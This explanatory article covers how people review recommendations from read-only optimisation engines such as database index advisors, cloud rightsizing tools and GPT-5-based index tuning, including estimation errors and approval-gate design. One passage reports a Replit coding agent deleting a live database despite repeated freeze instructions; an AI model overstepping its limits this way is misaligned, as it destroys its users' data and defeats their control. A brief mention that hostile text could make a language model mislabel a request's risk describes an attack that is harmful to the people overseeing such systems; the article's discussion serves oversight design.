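# Human approval of recommendations from read-only AI optimisation engines

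## What is a read-only recommendation engine, and what is its reviewer asked to do?

A recommendation engine is software that analyses the state of a system and proposes changes meant to improve a stated measure, such as cost, speed or energy use. A read-only engine may observe the system but may not change it, so a person must accept or reject each proposal. Companies use these engines on databases, cloud accounts, computing clusters and industrial plant. Some engines are language models, and others are search programs of a much older type.

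Suppose an online shop keeps all its orders in one large table. Its staff often look up a single customer's orders, and these lookups have become slow. An engine that reads the database's query statistics identifies the slow query and proposes an index on the customer column. The shop's database administrator has to approve or reject the proposal.

An index is a lookup structure that leads the database to matching rows without a scan of the whole table. PostgreSQL's *Introduction* to indexes, part of the manual for a widely used open-source database, compares it to the index at the back of a book. An index takes up storage and slows writes, because the database has to update it when the table changes. By default, PostgreSQL also blocks writes to a table while it builds the index, which can take a long time on a large table, according to the manual. The shop would be unable to take new orders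 during that time. PostgreSQL can build an index without blocking writes, but that option has its own caveats, and the administrator has to know to use it.

### The recommendation and the gate

Azure SQL Database, Microsoft's cloud database service, offers almost exactly this choice. According to Microsoft's *Database Advisor performance recommendations for Azure SQL Database*, the service continuously monitors queries and proposes an index once its confidence that one is missing is high enough. Microsoft's *Find and apply performance recommendations* describes the administrator's part. The administrator opens a list of proposals ranked as high, medium or low impact, selects one, and can view the script that would create the index. The administrator can then apply or discard the recommendation with a button, or copy the script and run it by hand.

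The approval gate is the point at which the proposed index waits for this decision, and the reviewer is the administrator. Azure lets an account with the Reader role see the recommendations but requires a role with broader permissions to apply one.

Read-only access is permission to observe a system but not to change it. Products with labels that suggest read-only access do not always provide it. Azure's service can create indexes itself and waits for a person only because of a setting. Oracle's automatic indexing feature has a "report only" mode, but Oracle explains that the software still builds candidate indexes in this mode to test them. It hides them from applications, so queries run as before, but maintaining them can slow writes somewhat. Oracle advises anyone who wants to evaluate the feature without modifying a production system to run it on a copy. A strictly read-only engine has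 no credentials that would let it build anything.

At a minimum, the shop's administrator should check whether the slow query matters and will keep running, whether the index would speed it up, how the index would affect other work on the table (every new order is a write), and whether this is a sensible hour to build it. The script shows only the change that approval would make to the database, and the impact label gives only a predicted benefit.

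Rubber-stamping is approving a recommendation without a check that could have led to its rejection. The speed of an approval is a poor sign of rubber-stamping. An administrator who knows the orders table well may need only ten seconds to check a recommendation and approve it. A colleague may spend ten minutes reading the engine's own explanation and still be rubber-stamping, if nothing in it could have changed their decision. A high approval rate is also weak evidence, since most of a good engine's proposals are good.

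Among publicly known uses, such engines are most widespread in databases. Das, Grbic and colleagues reported in *Automatically Indexing Millions of Databases in Microsoft Azure SQL Database* that their service generated index recommendations for every database on the platform. In cloud accounts, similar engines look for mostly idle servers and propose smaller or cheaper ones. Kubernetes, which many companies use to run programs across a cluster of machines, has an add-on that can estimate how much memory and processor time each program needs and leave the change to a person. In 2016, Google began giving its data-centre operators machine-made cooling recommendations, which the operators vetted and carried out. Two years later, it let software control the cooling directly.

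### How much of the work the engine does

A standard way to describe such arrangements comes from research on cockpits, control rooms and other places where people supervise machines. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each function to a greater or lesser degree. In the shop's case, the engine gathers the query statistics, identifies which queries are slow and what might help them, and chooses one index to propose, but does not create it. A read-only engine therefore automates the first three functions, often almost completely, but not the fourth.

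An older scale puts the whole arrangement on a single line. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on machines that people operate remotely under water, set out ten levels of automation. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. The levels that matter here lie in the middle:

- Level 4: the computer suggests one course of action.
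- Level 5: the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
- Level 6: the computer allows the human a limited time for a veto, then acts.
- Level 7: the computer acts, then informs the human.

A strictly read-only engine sits at level 4. The administrator reads the suggestion and, if they want the index, creates it themselves. Adding an apply button moves the arrangement to level 5, even if the engine never gains write access, because approval then triggers other software that has it. Azure's automatic tuning, which applies recommendations as they arrive and keeps a history for people to consult, is roughly level 7. It also slightly resembles level 6, because it never applies a recommendation that an administrator has discarded from the list unless someone undoes the discard.

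So the same index proposal can reach the database at level 4, 5 or 7, depending on a setting and on which button someone presses. Microsoft's defaults vary by feature and product. In Azure SQL Database, automatic index creation is off for new servers, but a feature that returns a query to its last good execution plan (the steps the database follows to answer it) when a newer plan is slower is on. This is possibly because the database has already run and measured the old plan, whereas the benefit of a new index is still a forecast. In the SQL database in Fabric, Microsoft's data analytics platform, automatic index creation is on by default. Das and colleagues also reported that Azure SQL Database implemented its index recommendations automatically for a large fraction of the databases.

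Level 4 is less than halfway up the single scale, but looking at the four functions separately shows how much the engine does. By the time a proposal reaches the reviewer, the engine has done nearly all the analysis and chosen an option, and the reviewer hasn't seen the evidence behind it. Parasuraman and colleagues stressed that automation changes what people do, not just how much. An administrator who once looked for missing indexes now judges indexes that the engine has found. This task is different and not obviously easier, since Das and colleagues call index management challenging even for expert administrators.

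### Engines that recommend and agents that ask

Many people know the approval gate from other software, such as Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic that edits files and runs commands itself. In its manual mode, it stops to ask the user's permission for individual actions. The user accepts or rejects each proposal, as the administrator does, but the agent already has the means to act, and the prompt is a check within its own software. If the user switches the prompts off, the agent runs its commands without asking. A read-only engine cannot add the index itself, so the lookups stay slow unless the shop's administrator accepts it.

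The pace differs too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that developers make dozens or hundreds of permission decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. Users approved 97% of these prompts. Anthropic says most of the commands were probably safe and routine, but that a rate this high suggests many users click by reflex. When the agent instead presented a plan for the whole task, users rejected it 39% of the time.

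An index recommendation is more like the plan than the permission prompt. It arrives as a complete proposal, it can wait in a list for a day, and there may be only a handful in a week. That gives some reason for moderate hope that it will get better review than permission prompts do. Users can reject a plan as a matter of taste or because the agent misunderstood the request, so a high rejection rate does not show that they find the dangerous plans.

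A read-only recommendation engine differs from an agent in its permissions, not in its underlying technology. In *Evaluating the Practical Effectiveness of LLM-Driven Index Tuning on Microsoft SQL Server*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GPT-5 a query, a description of the tables and the database's current plan for running the query, and asked it for a list of commands that would create useful indexes. The researchers then ran the commands themselves. This made GPT-5 a read-only recommendation engine, but it would have been an agent if it had been given a database login and the right to execute commands.

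Few experiments have measured how many bad recommendations database administrators or plant operators stop. Most of what researchers know about reviewers comes from medicine and from AI agents that ask permission before acting, and neither setting matches the administrator's.

Anthropic ran a controlled experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which it replaced one permission prompt per session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had less to lose than an administrator whose shop may stop taking orders. They also had less time per decision. Both differences suggest that the administrator would do better. However, the administrator may find a bad proposal harder to spot, because a bad index proposal looks just like a good one and lacks the visible signs of danger that a dangerous command often has. It is hard to say whether this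 outweighs the other two differences. Anthropic now prefers an automatic check to manual prompts for most users, but it still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when the stakes are high and the change affects production infrastructure, and a change to the shop's orders table could well qualify.

Medicine is the closer match in one respect, since the software suggests and the doctor decides. In the best-known experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product, and their ratings became far less accurate when the suggestion was wrong. Psychologists use the term automation bias for this tendency to follow a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. But the review *Augmentation or erosion* cautions against applying the figures directly to practice. The AI product did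 not exist, and after ten correct suggestions that built up trust, 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong, an error rate few hospitals would tolerate. Even within medical imaging, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound sonographers, labels its own conclusions as extrapolation, noting that the controlled experiments come from mammography, chest X-rays and pathology.

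Findings from mammography apply less directly to database indexes. A radiologist can form an independent opinion from the image on the screen, while a database administrator has to judge a forecast of how the database would behave with the new index. However, the administrator can measure whether the index helped and drop a bad one the next morning, whereas a missed tumour may not come to light for years. The general finding that people with relevant expertise often follow wrong advice from a machine probably still applies, though the percentages probably differ.

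### Why have a reviewer at all

One reason is that the reviewer has information the engine lacks. Query statistics cover only past queries, whereas the administrator may know that the slow lookups came from an audit that ended yesterday, or that the shop will move its old orders to an archive next week. Microsoft notes that its service works better with consistent query patterns than with irregular bursts of activity. An engine may also leave out an obvious factor. Oracle acknowledges that before version 23ai of its database, automatic indexing did not account for the extra work a new index adds to writes, which could slow down systems with very heavy writing. An administrator who knew how fast the orders came in could have taken this into account.

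Oracle's newer version takes that drawback into account itself. Azure's engine likewise holds back an index that would push the database above 90% of its maximum size, a check an administrator might otherwise have had to make. Once someone writes this sort of knowledge down, it tends to be built into the engine. The reviewer is left with knowledge that nobody has recorded in a form the engine can read, such as next week's plans.

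Engines also make mistakes with the information they do have, and a reviewer may catch some of them. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-5 with Microsoft's established index advisor, which searches for the indexes with the lowest estimated cost. They asked GPT-5 about each query five times and timed the queries with the indexes it proposed. At its best, GPT-5 found indexes that made 31% of the queries at least a fifth faster than the advisor's did. At its worst, it fell far behind the advisor, and some of its proposals made queries much slower than before the change. The advisor can also slow queries down when its cost estimates are wrong.

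The researchers concluded from these results that adopting the model's proposals directly would be imprudent and that validation is essential. They use "validation" to mean running the queries with the new index in place and measuring the result, which requires no human judgement. The risk of error is therefore a reason to have some check between the proposal and the production database. It is a reason to use a human reviewer only where the reviewer catches errors that a test would miss, or where nobody can run the test.

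The remaining reason for having a reviewer is accountability, which has little to do with accuracy. If the new index halts the shop on a busy afternoon, its owners will want to know who decided to build it and why, and they will want someone to explain the decision, fix the problem and take any blame that is due. Software cannot do this, and the engine's vendor is far away and knows nothing about the shop. An approval gate records a name for each change whether or not that person looked closely. A company that wants a reviewer chiefly for accountability can therefore have a complete record of approvals and still not know how many bad recommendations its reviewers would stop.

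## How does an engine turn system state into a recommendation, and where do errors enter?

Most engines that recommend database indexes work in roughly the same way. *ML-Powered Index Tuning* (Siddiqui and Wu, 2023), an overview from Microsoft Research, describes three stages: the engine analyses the queries, generates candidate indexes, and searches for the set of candidates that would most reduce the total work the database does to run the queries.

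### How an index advisor works

The engine begins with query statistics. *AIM* (Yadav, Valluri and Zaït, 2023) describes the software that manages indexes on thousands of Meta's databases. The software, also called AIM, treats queries that differ only in the values they contain as one query, so lookups of different customers' orders at the online shop would be counted together. For each query, it records how often the query runs, how much processor time it takes, and what share of the data it reads is then discarded. A query that reads a million rows to return ten probably needs an index. AIM multiplies the processor time by the discarded share to estimate the most that an index could save, and it skips queries whose estimate is below a threshold, such as a twentieth of one processor core.

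The engine then generates candidate indexes from the columns that each query uses to filter, join, group or sort rows. The shop's slow query filters by customer, so an index on the customer column is a candidate. An index can also include several columns, and their order matters. An index on customer and then date helps to find one customer's orders but does little to find all the orders from one day. Siddiqui and Wu found that 60% to 70% of the indexes that look relevant from a query's text would not speed up the query significantly.

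The engine uses the database's query optimiser to compare candidates without building them. The optimiser chooses an execution plan for each query by estimating the cost of the alternatives from statistics such as the number of rows in each table and how often each value occurs. The engine describes a hypothetical index to the optimiser, which returns the plan it would choose if the index existed and that plan's estimated cost. This what-if estimate predicts how the system would perform after a change that nobody has made. According to Siddiqui and Wu, these requests to the optimiser take up 70% to 80% of the running time of a leading index advisor.

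Finally, the engine searches for the best set of indexes. Ding, Das and colleagues (2019), in *AI Meets AI*, and Yadav and colleagues state the problem in almost the same terms:

$$\text{choose } C \text{ to minimise } \sum_{q} w_q \cdot \text{cost}(q, C) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{size}(C) \le B$$

Here $C$ is a set of indexes, $\text{cost}(q, C)$ is the estimated cost of running query $q$ once with those indexes, $w_q$ is the weight of the query (often how many times it runs), and $B$ is the storage budget. An engine can also rule out any set that would slow a single query by more than some limit, and Ding and colleagues give 20% as an example.

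Suppose the shop's database runs three queries. One finds a customer's orders, one lists a day's orders for the warehouse, and one adds a new order. The engine is evaluating a 3 GB index on the customer column and a 2 GB index on the date column, within a storage budget of 6 GB. The table shows the what-if estimate for one run of each query, in the optimiser's cost units.

| Query | Runs per hour | No new index | Customer index | Date index | Both |
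|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a customer's orders | 1,000 | 50 | 2 | 50 | 2 |
| List a day's orders | 100 | 80 | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Add a new order | 4,000 | 20 | 22 | 22 | 24 |
| **Total cost per hour** | | **138,000** | **98,000** | **139,000** | **99,000** |

The customer index alone gives the lowest total, 29% below the present one. The date index cuts the work of each warehouse query to an eighth, but that query runs only 100 times an hour, so the index saves 7,000 units while adding 8,000 to new orders. With a budget of 2 GB, only the date index would fit, so the engine would have nothing worthwhile to propose.

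Each additional candidate index doubles the number of possible sets, so forty candidates give more than a trillion, too many to compare. Engines therefore usually use greedy search, in which they add the index with the largest estimated benefit, then repeatedly add the next best given those already chosen, until the budget runs out. This can miss indexes that help only in combination. Yadav and colleagues found that, on a workload with many complex joins (queries that combine several tables), AIM's indexes allowed 27% more throughput than those of a greedy algorithm that adds one column at a time.

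Finally, the engine drops proposals whose forecast gain is too small. If the shop's threshold is 10%, the customer index passes and reaches the administrator with a forecast gain of 29%.

This method can work well. Yadav and colleagues removed the existing indexes from test copies of several of Meta's production databases and had AIM choose new ones from scratch. They report that AIM's indexes performed about as well as the ones database administrators had made by hand, and that AIM needed fewer of them for five of the seven products they list. However, AIM builds and tests its candidate indexes on a copy of the database before adding any to the real one, so these results do not show how accurate its estimates are on their own.

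### Machine sizes from usage percentiles

Rightsizing tools, such as Compute Optimizer from Amazon Web Services (AWS), use a much simpler method to recommend smaller or larger servers. AWS's *PutRecommendationPreferences* reference page lists the tool's defaults for virtual servers as a processor threshold at the 99.5th percentile of use and 20% headroom for both processor and memory. By default, the tool analyses the past 14 days, according to AWS.

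Suppose the shop's web server has eight processors, and for 99.5% of the past two weeks it used no more than two processors' worth of capacity. With 20% headroom, it needs about two and a half processors, so the tool could recommend a machine with four. According to AWS, the tool offers up to three options for each server and ranks them by savings, performance risk and migration effort.

A reviewer can use a usage graph and some arithmetic to check this reasoning and spot a weakness in the method. Half a percent of two weeks is about 100 minutes, so the server could need all eight processors for its busiest 100 minutes without affecting the percentile. Those minutes may matter most to the shop if it holds a one-hour sale every second Friday.

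### Indexes from a language model

A language model can propose indexes without what-if estimates or a search of its own. In the March 2026 test on Microsoft SQL Server, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5 typically took one to two minutes to read a query, its tables and its current plan, then write a recommendation.

The test compared GPT-5 with Microsoft's Database Tuning Advisor, which uses what-if estimates as described above. The researchers used 127 queries, 22 from a public benchmark and 105 from four companies that use SQL Server. For each of GPT-5's five answers to a query, they built the indexes, ran the query five times and took the median time.

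The best of the five answers was at least comparable to the advisor's for about 67% of the queries, but someone who asks only once can't choose the best of five. On the public benchmark, GPT-5's worst answer did not beat the advisor's on any query. For one of the companies, the worst answer brought no improvement on most queries and slowed a few so much that they hit the five-minute time limit.

GPT-5's indexes tended to outperform the advisor's where the advisor had relied on inaccurate estimates from the optimiser. In one case, the estimated cost of a query was 34 with the advisor's indexes and 41 with GPT-5's, so an engine that relied on these estimates would have chosen the advisor's. The query took about 10 seconds before the change, 111 seconds with the advisor's indexes and 4 seconds with GPT-5's.

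The researchers found a few simple rules of thumb in GPT-5's written reasoning, such as replacing the most resource-intensive full table scans with indexes and ignoring small tables. They then wrote an ordinary program that follows similar rules and always gives the same answer for the same input. On the queries where GPT-5 had beaten the advisor, this program also beat the advisor about 60% of the time, and it roughly matched or beat GPT-5 about 40% of the time. GPT-5's advantage therefore seems to come more from not relying on faulty estimates than from deep analysis of the query.

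GPT-5 was less reliable when it was given several queries at once. In one company's workload, a single query accounted for 60% of the running time. When the researchers asked about that query alone, about half of GPT-5's answers were as good as the advisor's or better. When they added three other queries to the request, fewer than 5% were, even though the request showed which query had the highest estimated cost.

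### When the estimate is wrong

Ding and colleagues examined how often an estimated improvement is really a regression, meaning a change that makes performance worse. They took a small random sample of pairs of execution plans from public benchmarks and several customers' databases. Both plans in a pair were for the same query, and the optimiser had given the second a lower estimated cost. In about 20–30% of cases, the second plan used more processor time. Some plans with an estimated cost two to ten times lower used at least twice as much.

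Ding and colleagues' 20–30% figure is about pairs of plans, including some with only a small estimated difference. An index advisor searches for large gains, so the figure does not measure what share of its recommendations are bad. *Understanding and Detecting Query Performance Regression in Practical Index Tuning* (Wu, Dutt and colleagues, 2025) studied the advisor's actual recommendations. It also used a higher threshold, counting a regression only if a query took at least 50% longer.

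The researchers used the Database Tuning Advisor on 724 queries from 14 workloads, built the indexes it recommended, and timed the queries before and after. They found regressions in 6.35% of cases. When they let the advisor add only one index at a time, 10.22% of the steps caused a regression. In a third test, they simulated the later addition and removal of indexes on a well-tuned database. This produced almost 1.2 million pairs of plans, of which 7.44% were regressions. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier report that Microsoft had to revert about 11% of the indexes its service had created automatically in Azure SQL Database. A reviewer should probably expect about one proposal in ten from this kind of engine to seriously harm at least one query.

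A few regressions can outweigh many improvements. In the one-index-at-a-time test, nearly 90% of the steps caused no regression, but the total running time rose from 11.1 to 15.1 hours. One company's workload caused the increase. Eight of its regressions turned about 8 minutes of work into more than 3 hours.

When a new index slows a query, the usual cause is that the optimiser underestimates how many rows it will have to process. A nested-loop join combines two tables by taking each row from one and looking up the matching rows in the other. Each lookup is quick if the second table has a suitable index, so the method works well for ten rows but badly for ten million. A new index makes the method look efficient, and an optimiser that underestimates the number of rows will switch to it. Wu and colleagues listed 28 significant regressions that they could attribute to a recognisable change in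 the plan, and 23 of them involved a new and inefficient nested-loop join. In one example, the optimiser estimated 53,000 rows when there were 4.4 million, and that part of the query slowed from 1.9 seconds to 5.4.

This example also has a subtler problem. When an advisor recommends an index, it also recommends new statistics about the data, which can change the optimiser's choices even without the index. Here, the new statistics alone led the optimiser to a plan that was slower still. The advisor counted the index as an improvement because it beat that plan, although the database had never used that plan and its actual plan was much faster. A reviewer who saw only the forecast gain could not have known that the baseline was wrong.

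To detect regressions before anyone builds the index, Ding and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on records of past executions to predict which of two plans would use fewer resources. They report that it made up to five times fewer errors than the optimiser's estimates, and that an advisor using it caused almost no regressions. When Wu and colleagues tried the same method on databases absent from its training data, it did poorly and sometimes gave worse results than accepting every recommendation. This was a hard test, because Ding and colleagues had anticipated the difficulty and proposed retraining the model on each database's own records.

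Wu and colleagues also tried two newer machine-learning methods. Both methods had a catch rate (the share of bad recommendations that a check stops) of zero on almost all the workloads. Their accuracy was still high because bad recommendations are rare, so a detector that never raises an alarm is right about 90% of the time, as is a reviewer who approves everything.

The researchers' own detector follows a simple rule. It looks for an expensive nested-loop join that appears only in the new plan. It then checks how far the optimiser underestimated the number of rows when the query last ran, using a correction factor for each input to the join:

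$$f = \max\left(\frac{\text{actual rows}}{\text{estimated rows}},\ 1\right)$$

If the optimiser estimated 1,000 rows and there were 50,000, the factor is 50. The detector recalculates the cost of both plans with these factors and flags the new plan if its cost is now higher. On one public benchmark, the advisor's recommendations cut total running time by 33%. Rejecting the flagged ones increased the reduction to 53%, compared with 40% for Ding and colleagues' method and 59% for a perfect detector. The detector can still miss a regression or raise a false alarm when the old plan has no step that corresponds to the new join, because the detector then has no actual row counts to use.

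Estimates are unreliable outside index tuning too. *Deploying a Steered Query Optimizer in Production at Microsoft* (Zhang, Interlandi and colleagues, 2022) describes QO-Advisor, an engine for the system that processes much of Microsoft's own data. That system's optimiser has 256 rules for constructing a plan, and QO-Advisor recommends switching one of them on or off for a recurring job. In tests of its recommendations on 950 jobs, the researchers found no real correlation between the estimated saving and the change in running time. Over 40% of the jobs with large estimated savings became slower.

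In this system, at least, the estimates were still useful for screening out disastrous plans, though not for picking the good ones from the rest. When the researchers ignored the estimates and switched rules at random, some of the new plans were orders of magnitude slower, so a round of tests that usually took half a day was unfinished after three days.

Another approach is to correct the estimates with measurements. *UTune* (2026) describes an index advisor that learns from how real queries execute and relies less on what-if estimates where they are uncertain. A read-only engine can learn this way only from indexes that people have approved and built.

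### When the engine lacks information

Errors can also enter when an engine's reasoning is correct but its data are incomplete or out of date. When AWS added the option of a longer analysis period to Compute Optimizer, it acknowledged that 14 days of data had not produced relevant recommendations for workloads with monthly or quarterly patterns. If the shop's accounting server is busy only at the end of each quarter, it will look almost idle for most of the year. Yadav and colleagues mention the same problem with databases, where some queries, such as those for monthly reports, recur only at long intervals. Meta therefore keeps checking for regressions after AIM has added an index.

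Some measurements may be missing. Harness, which sells software for managing cloud costs, tells customers that its recommendations can account for memory only if they install an extra program on every server or supply data from another monitoring product. Without memory data, an engine cannot tell whether a server with idle processors is short of memory.

Errors also enter when the data is out of date. QO-Advisor works from records that typically become available within three days, so its recommendations can miss recent activity. The optimiser's statistics can be even older. If the shop has gained a wholesale customer with 200,000 orders since the database last updated its statistics, the optimiser may estimate that a lookup for that customer will return only a dozen rows. An underestimate like this can lead it to choose a bad nested-loop join.

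### When the objective leaves something out

An engine with perfect estimates and complete data will still give bad advice if it minimises the wrong quantity. In the shop's example, an engine that ignored the work of adding new orders would calculate a total of 10,000 units with the customer index alone and 3,000 with both indexes. It would propose both, although the date index adds more work than it saves. Engines like this exist. Yadav and colleagues point out that a popular add-on for testing hypothetical indexes in PostgreSQL leaves out the work of keeping an index up to date.

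An engine tuned to improve one measure can worsen another for some jobs. QO-Advisor's developers tuned it to reduce compute hours, the total processor and data-transfer time that a job uses across all machines. In a trial with 70 jobs, compute hours fell by 14.3% overall, although the worst-affected job used 15% more. Waiting time for results also fell overall, by 8.9%, but about 20% of the jobs became slower, one of them by about 45%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this larger regression in waiting time to their focus on compute hours.

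Their focus was reasonable because waiting times fluctuated too much to measure reliably. Even when they ran the same job ten times with the same settings, the time varied by more than 5% for over 90% of jobs. An engine's objective may therefore reflect what its developers could measure, and a reviewer should not assume it includes everything the company cares about.

A similar problem arises when the formula weights queries by how often they run, because the engine will then favour a frequent but trivial query over a rare one that the shop needs to pay its staff. Yadav and colleagues consider a query's importance subjective and say that software cannot determine it automatically. AIM can use a weight that the query's author supplies.

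### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Even if an engine's estimates are right on average, its estimates for the options it recommends will be too high, because it recommends the options with the highest estimates. Some of these options are good, and others rank highly only because the engine overestimated them.

Suppose an engine compares 20 possible changes, none of which would have any effect. It estimates the benefit of each with a random error that follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the errors are independent. About half of the changes will appear to be harmful and half beneficial, and the engine will recommend whichever looks best. The average forecast for the winner is the expected value of the largest of $n$ random errors:

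$$E[\text{largest}] = \sigma \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, n\, \varphi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{n-1}\, dx$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors, and $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function. For 20 candidates, the integral is about 1.87, so the engine will on average forecast a gain of about 19 percentage points from a change that does nothing. The average is about 12 points with 5 candidates and about 25 with 100. Requiring a forecast of at least 10 points offers little protection, because at least one of the 20 useless changes will still pass about 97% of the time.

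Real cases are usually less extreme than the example. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, the paper that named the effect, reports that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. If one index is far better than the rest, the engine will choose it even without a favourable error in its estimate. Errors in what-if estimates are also unlikely to be independent, since one wrong row count can affect every candidate for a query. If half the variance in the example came from an error that all 20 candidates shared, the average forecast would fall from 19 points to 13.

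Giving an advisor more candidate indexes can make its recommendations worse. Wang and colleagues added GPT-5's indexes to the ones the Database Tuning Advisor normally considers and left the rest of the advisor unchanged. With more options, the advisor should find sets with a lower estimated cost. In practice, 44 of the 127 queries became at least 5% slower than with the advisor's usual recommendations, and only 30 became at least 5% faster. The researchers attribute the slowdowns to inaccurate cost estimates. The extra candidates also gave the advisor more chances to pick an index whose cost it had underestimated.

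Even real measurements can overstate the savings from recommended changes if the measurements are noisy. Zhang and colleagues took jobs for which QO-Advisor had found savings in a test and ran them again a week later. Over 40% were slower than with the default settings. The researchers attribute this to natural variation between runs. Because the jobs were selected for their savings in the first test, they included some that had shown a saving only because of a lucky run.

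Better statistical practice does not fully solve the problem either. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) studied decisions based on a model's predictions of what would happen under different policies, using refugee placement as their test case. They show that large false benefits can appear even when the model is accurate, the data come from a randomised process, and analysts use separate data to choose a policy and to evaluate it. What-if estimates are also a model's predictions of untried options, so there is reason to expect the same problem there.

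One remedy is to shrink each forecast towards the average benefit of all the candidates. Suppose the true benefits of possible indexes average zero with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the errors have a standard deviation of 10 points. The best guess for an index with a forecast gain of 20 points is then

$$20 \times \frac{5^2}{5^2 + 10^2} = 4 \text{ points}$$

Those two standard deviations are hard to determine. The right correction also depends on its purpose. *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows, for example, that someone who wants an accurate value for the chosen option needs a different correction from someone who wants to minimise regret over the choice.

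### What a reviewer would need to know

The page that Azure shows the shop's administrator, with its script and impact label, does not contain enough information to reveal most of these errors. To find a wrong estimate, the administrator would need the current and proposed plans, with the estimated number of rows at each step and, for the current plan, the actual number. They could then look for a new nested-loop join and check whether the optimiser has badly underestimated the rows that feed into it, much as Wu and colleagues' detector does. A language model's proposal may come without any estimate to check. The administrator could ask the model the same question several times, and if the answers differ widely, they would have good reason not to trust any of them without a test. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because the model could make the same mistake each time.

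Missing information is easier to find if the engine lists the dates its data cover and the measurements it lacks. The administrator can then check the shop's calendar to see whether those dates include the end of a month, a big sale or the annual accounts.

To notice that the objective omits something, the administrator would need to know the total estimated effect, the effect on each important query, including those that write data, and how the engine weighted the queries. AIM provides an explanation based on performance figures with each recommendation, which Yadav and colleagues say makes the changes easier to verify. Such an explanation can show what the engine counted, but the administrator still has to think of any factors it omitted.

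The administrator cannot tell from a single proposal how much of its forecast is luck, because a lucky estimate looks the same as an accurate one. The administrator would need to know how many candidates the engine compared and how accurate its earlier forecasts were. If the last 30 indexes had an average forecast gain of 25% and an average measured gain of 10%, the administrator should expect far less than the 29% that the engine now forecasts for the customer index.

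## What happens between a recommendation and its execution?

The engine has proposed an index on the customer column of the shop's orders table. In the simplest process, the administrator then carries out the change with one click. A well-built approval gate adds steps before and after the click, because a sound recommendation can still do harm if the database has changed since the analysis or if nobody measures the result. *From recommendation to remediation in 4 stages*, a guide from the search and monitoring software vendor Elastic, points out that a weak recommendation only wastes an engineer's time as long as the software can't carry it out.

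### The engine's credentials

The engine's database account can only read query statistics, table definitions and execution plans, so even a faulty engine cannot build an index that nobody has approved. Telling the engine not to change the database would be a poor substitute for this restriction. *Authorization you build*, a UT Austin lecture on controlling AI agents, describes how a programming agent on Replit erased a live database in July 2025 after repeated instructions to freeze all changes. The agent's credentials worked on the live database, and no software enforced the freeze.

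Some accounts are almost read-only. The AWS FinOps Agent answers questions about cloud spending and collects recommendations for reducing it. According to the AWS user guide (2026), the agent's role can read billing data, usage figures and server descriptions, but cannot resize or delete a server. It can, however, create and delete the rules that start the agent when spending jumps, provided the agent manages them. A company that needs a strictly read-only engine should therefore check its permissions.

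### The proposal record

An administrator who approves "an index to speed up customer lookups" has approved dozens of possible commands. UT Austin's lecture recommends that people approve one exact change, never a goal. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends that each request include a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and the history of the agent's work so far. For the shop's index, a full record might look like this:

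| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Proposal | No. 4127, version 1, created Tuesday 20 October, 09:10 |
| Target | Production database, table `orders` |
| Exact change | `CREATE INDEX ix_orders_customer ON orders (customer_id) WITH (ONLINE = ON)` |
| Reason | Customer lookups run 1,000 times an hour and scan the whole table |
| Evidence | Query statistics for 5–18 October; current and proposed plans, with row counts |
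| Gaps in the evidence | No month end and no sale in this period |
| Forecast per run | Customer lookup 50 → 2 units; day's orders 80 → 80; new order 20 → 22 |
| Forecast in total | 138,000 → 98,000 units an hour (29% less) |
| Track record | Last 30 indexes: average forecast gain 25%, average measured gain 10% |
| Risks | Slower new orders; 3 GB of storage; extra load during the build |
| Conditions that must still hold | Table definition unchanged; no other index starts with `customer_id`; at least 6 GB free; under 8,000 new orders an hour over the past day |
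| Time of execution | Wednesday 21 October, 02:00–04:00 |
| Test of success | After 72 hours, total processor time at least 10% lower and no important query more than 20% slower |
| Undo | `DROP INDEX ix_orders_customer ON orders` |
| If nobody responds | The proposal expires and nothing changes |

The command is written for Microsoft's SQL Server, where the `ONLINE` option lets the shop keep taking orders while the server builds the index. A reviewer who sees only "create an index on `customer_id`" could not tell whether the engine had included that option.

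The undo plan belongs in the record because writing it requires someone to find out, before the change, whether the change can be undone. Undoing an index change takes a single command, but restoring a deleted disk depends on a backup that someone has to make before the deletion.

### Routing by risk

An approval step that treats every recommendation alike either delays trivial changes or lets dangerous ones through with little scrutiny. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that sending everything to a reviewer leads to rubber-stamping, but it gives no figures.

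AWS's two guidance pages differ on small changes. The page on tiered oversight allows low-risk, reversible actions to run automatically, calls for notifying an operator of medium-risk ones, and reserves approval for high-risk or irreversible ones. The page on critical decisions requires one reviewer's approval even for low-risk changes, with stricter approval for deletions and payments. The shop's index is easy to drop, but building it at a bad time could slow the shop's main table. The shop could reasonably require approval for any index on the orders table and allow automatic indexes on a small table that few people use.

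The engine should not choose the approval route for its own proposals. If it did, any mistake that made a harmful change look harmless would also exempt the change from review. AWS recommends using fixed rules to choose the route, and warns that hostile text in the material a language model reads could cause it to label a request low-risk. Fixed rules can also reject some proposals before a person sees them, such as any index proposal whose script contains a command other than `CREATE INDEX`. In December 2026, AWS previewed Greenlight, which turns customers' policies into fixed rules for agents (Millward, 2026, *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*). According to *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026), most organisations still have people check each step an agent takes.

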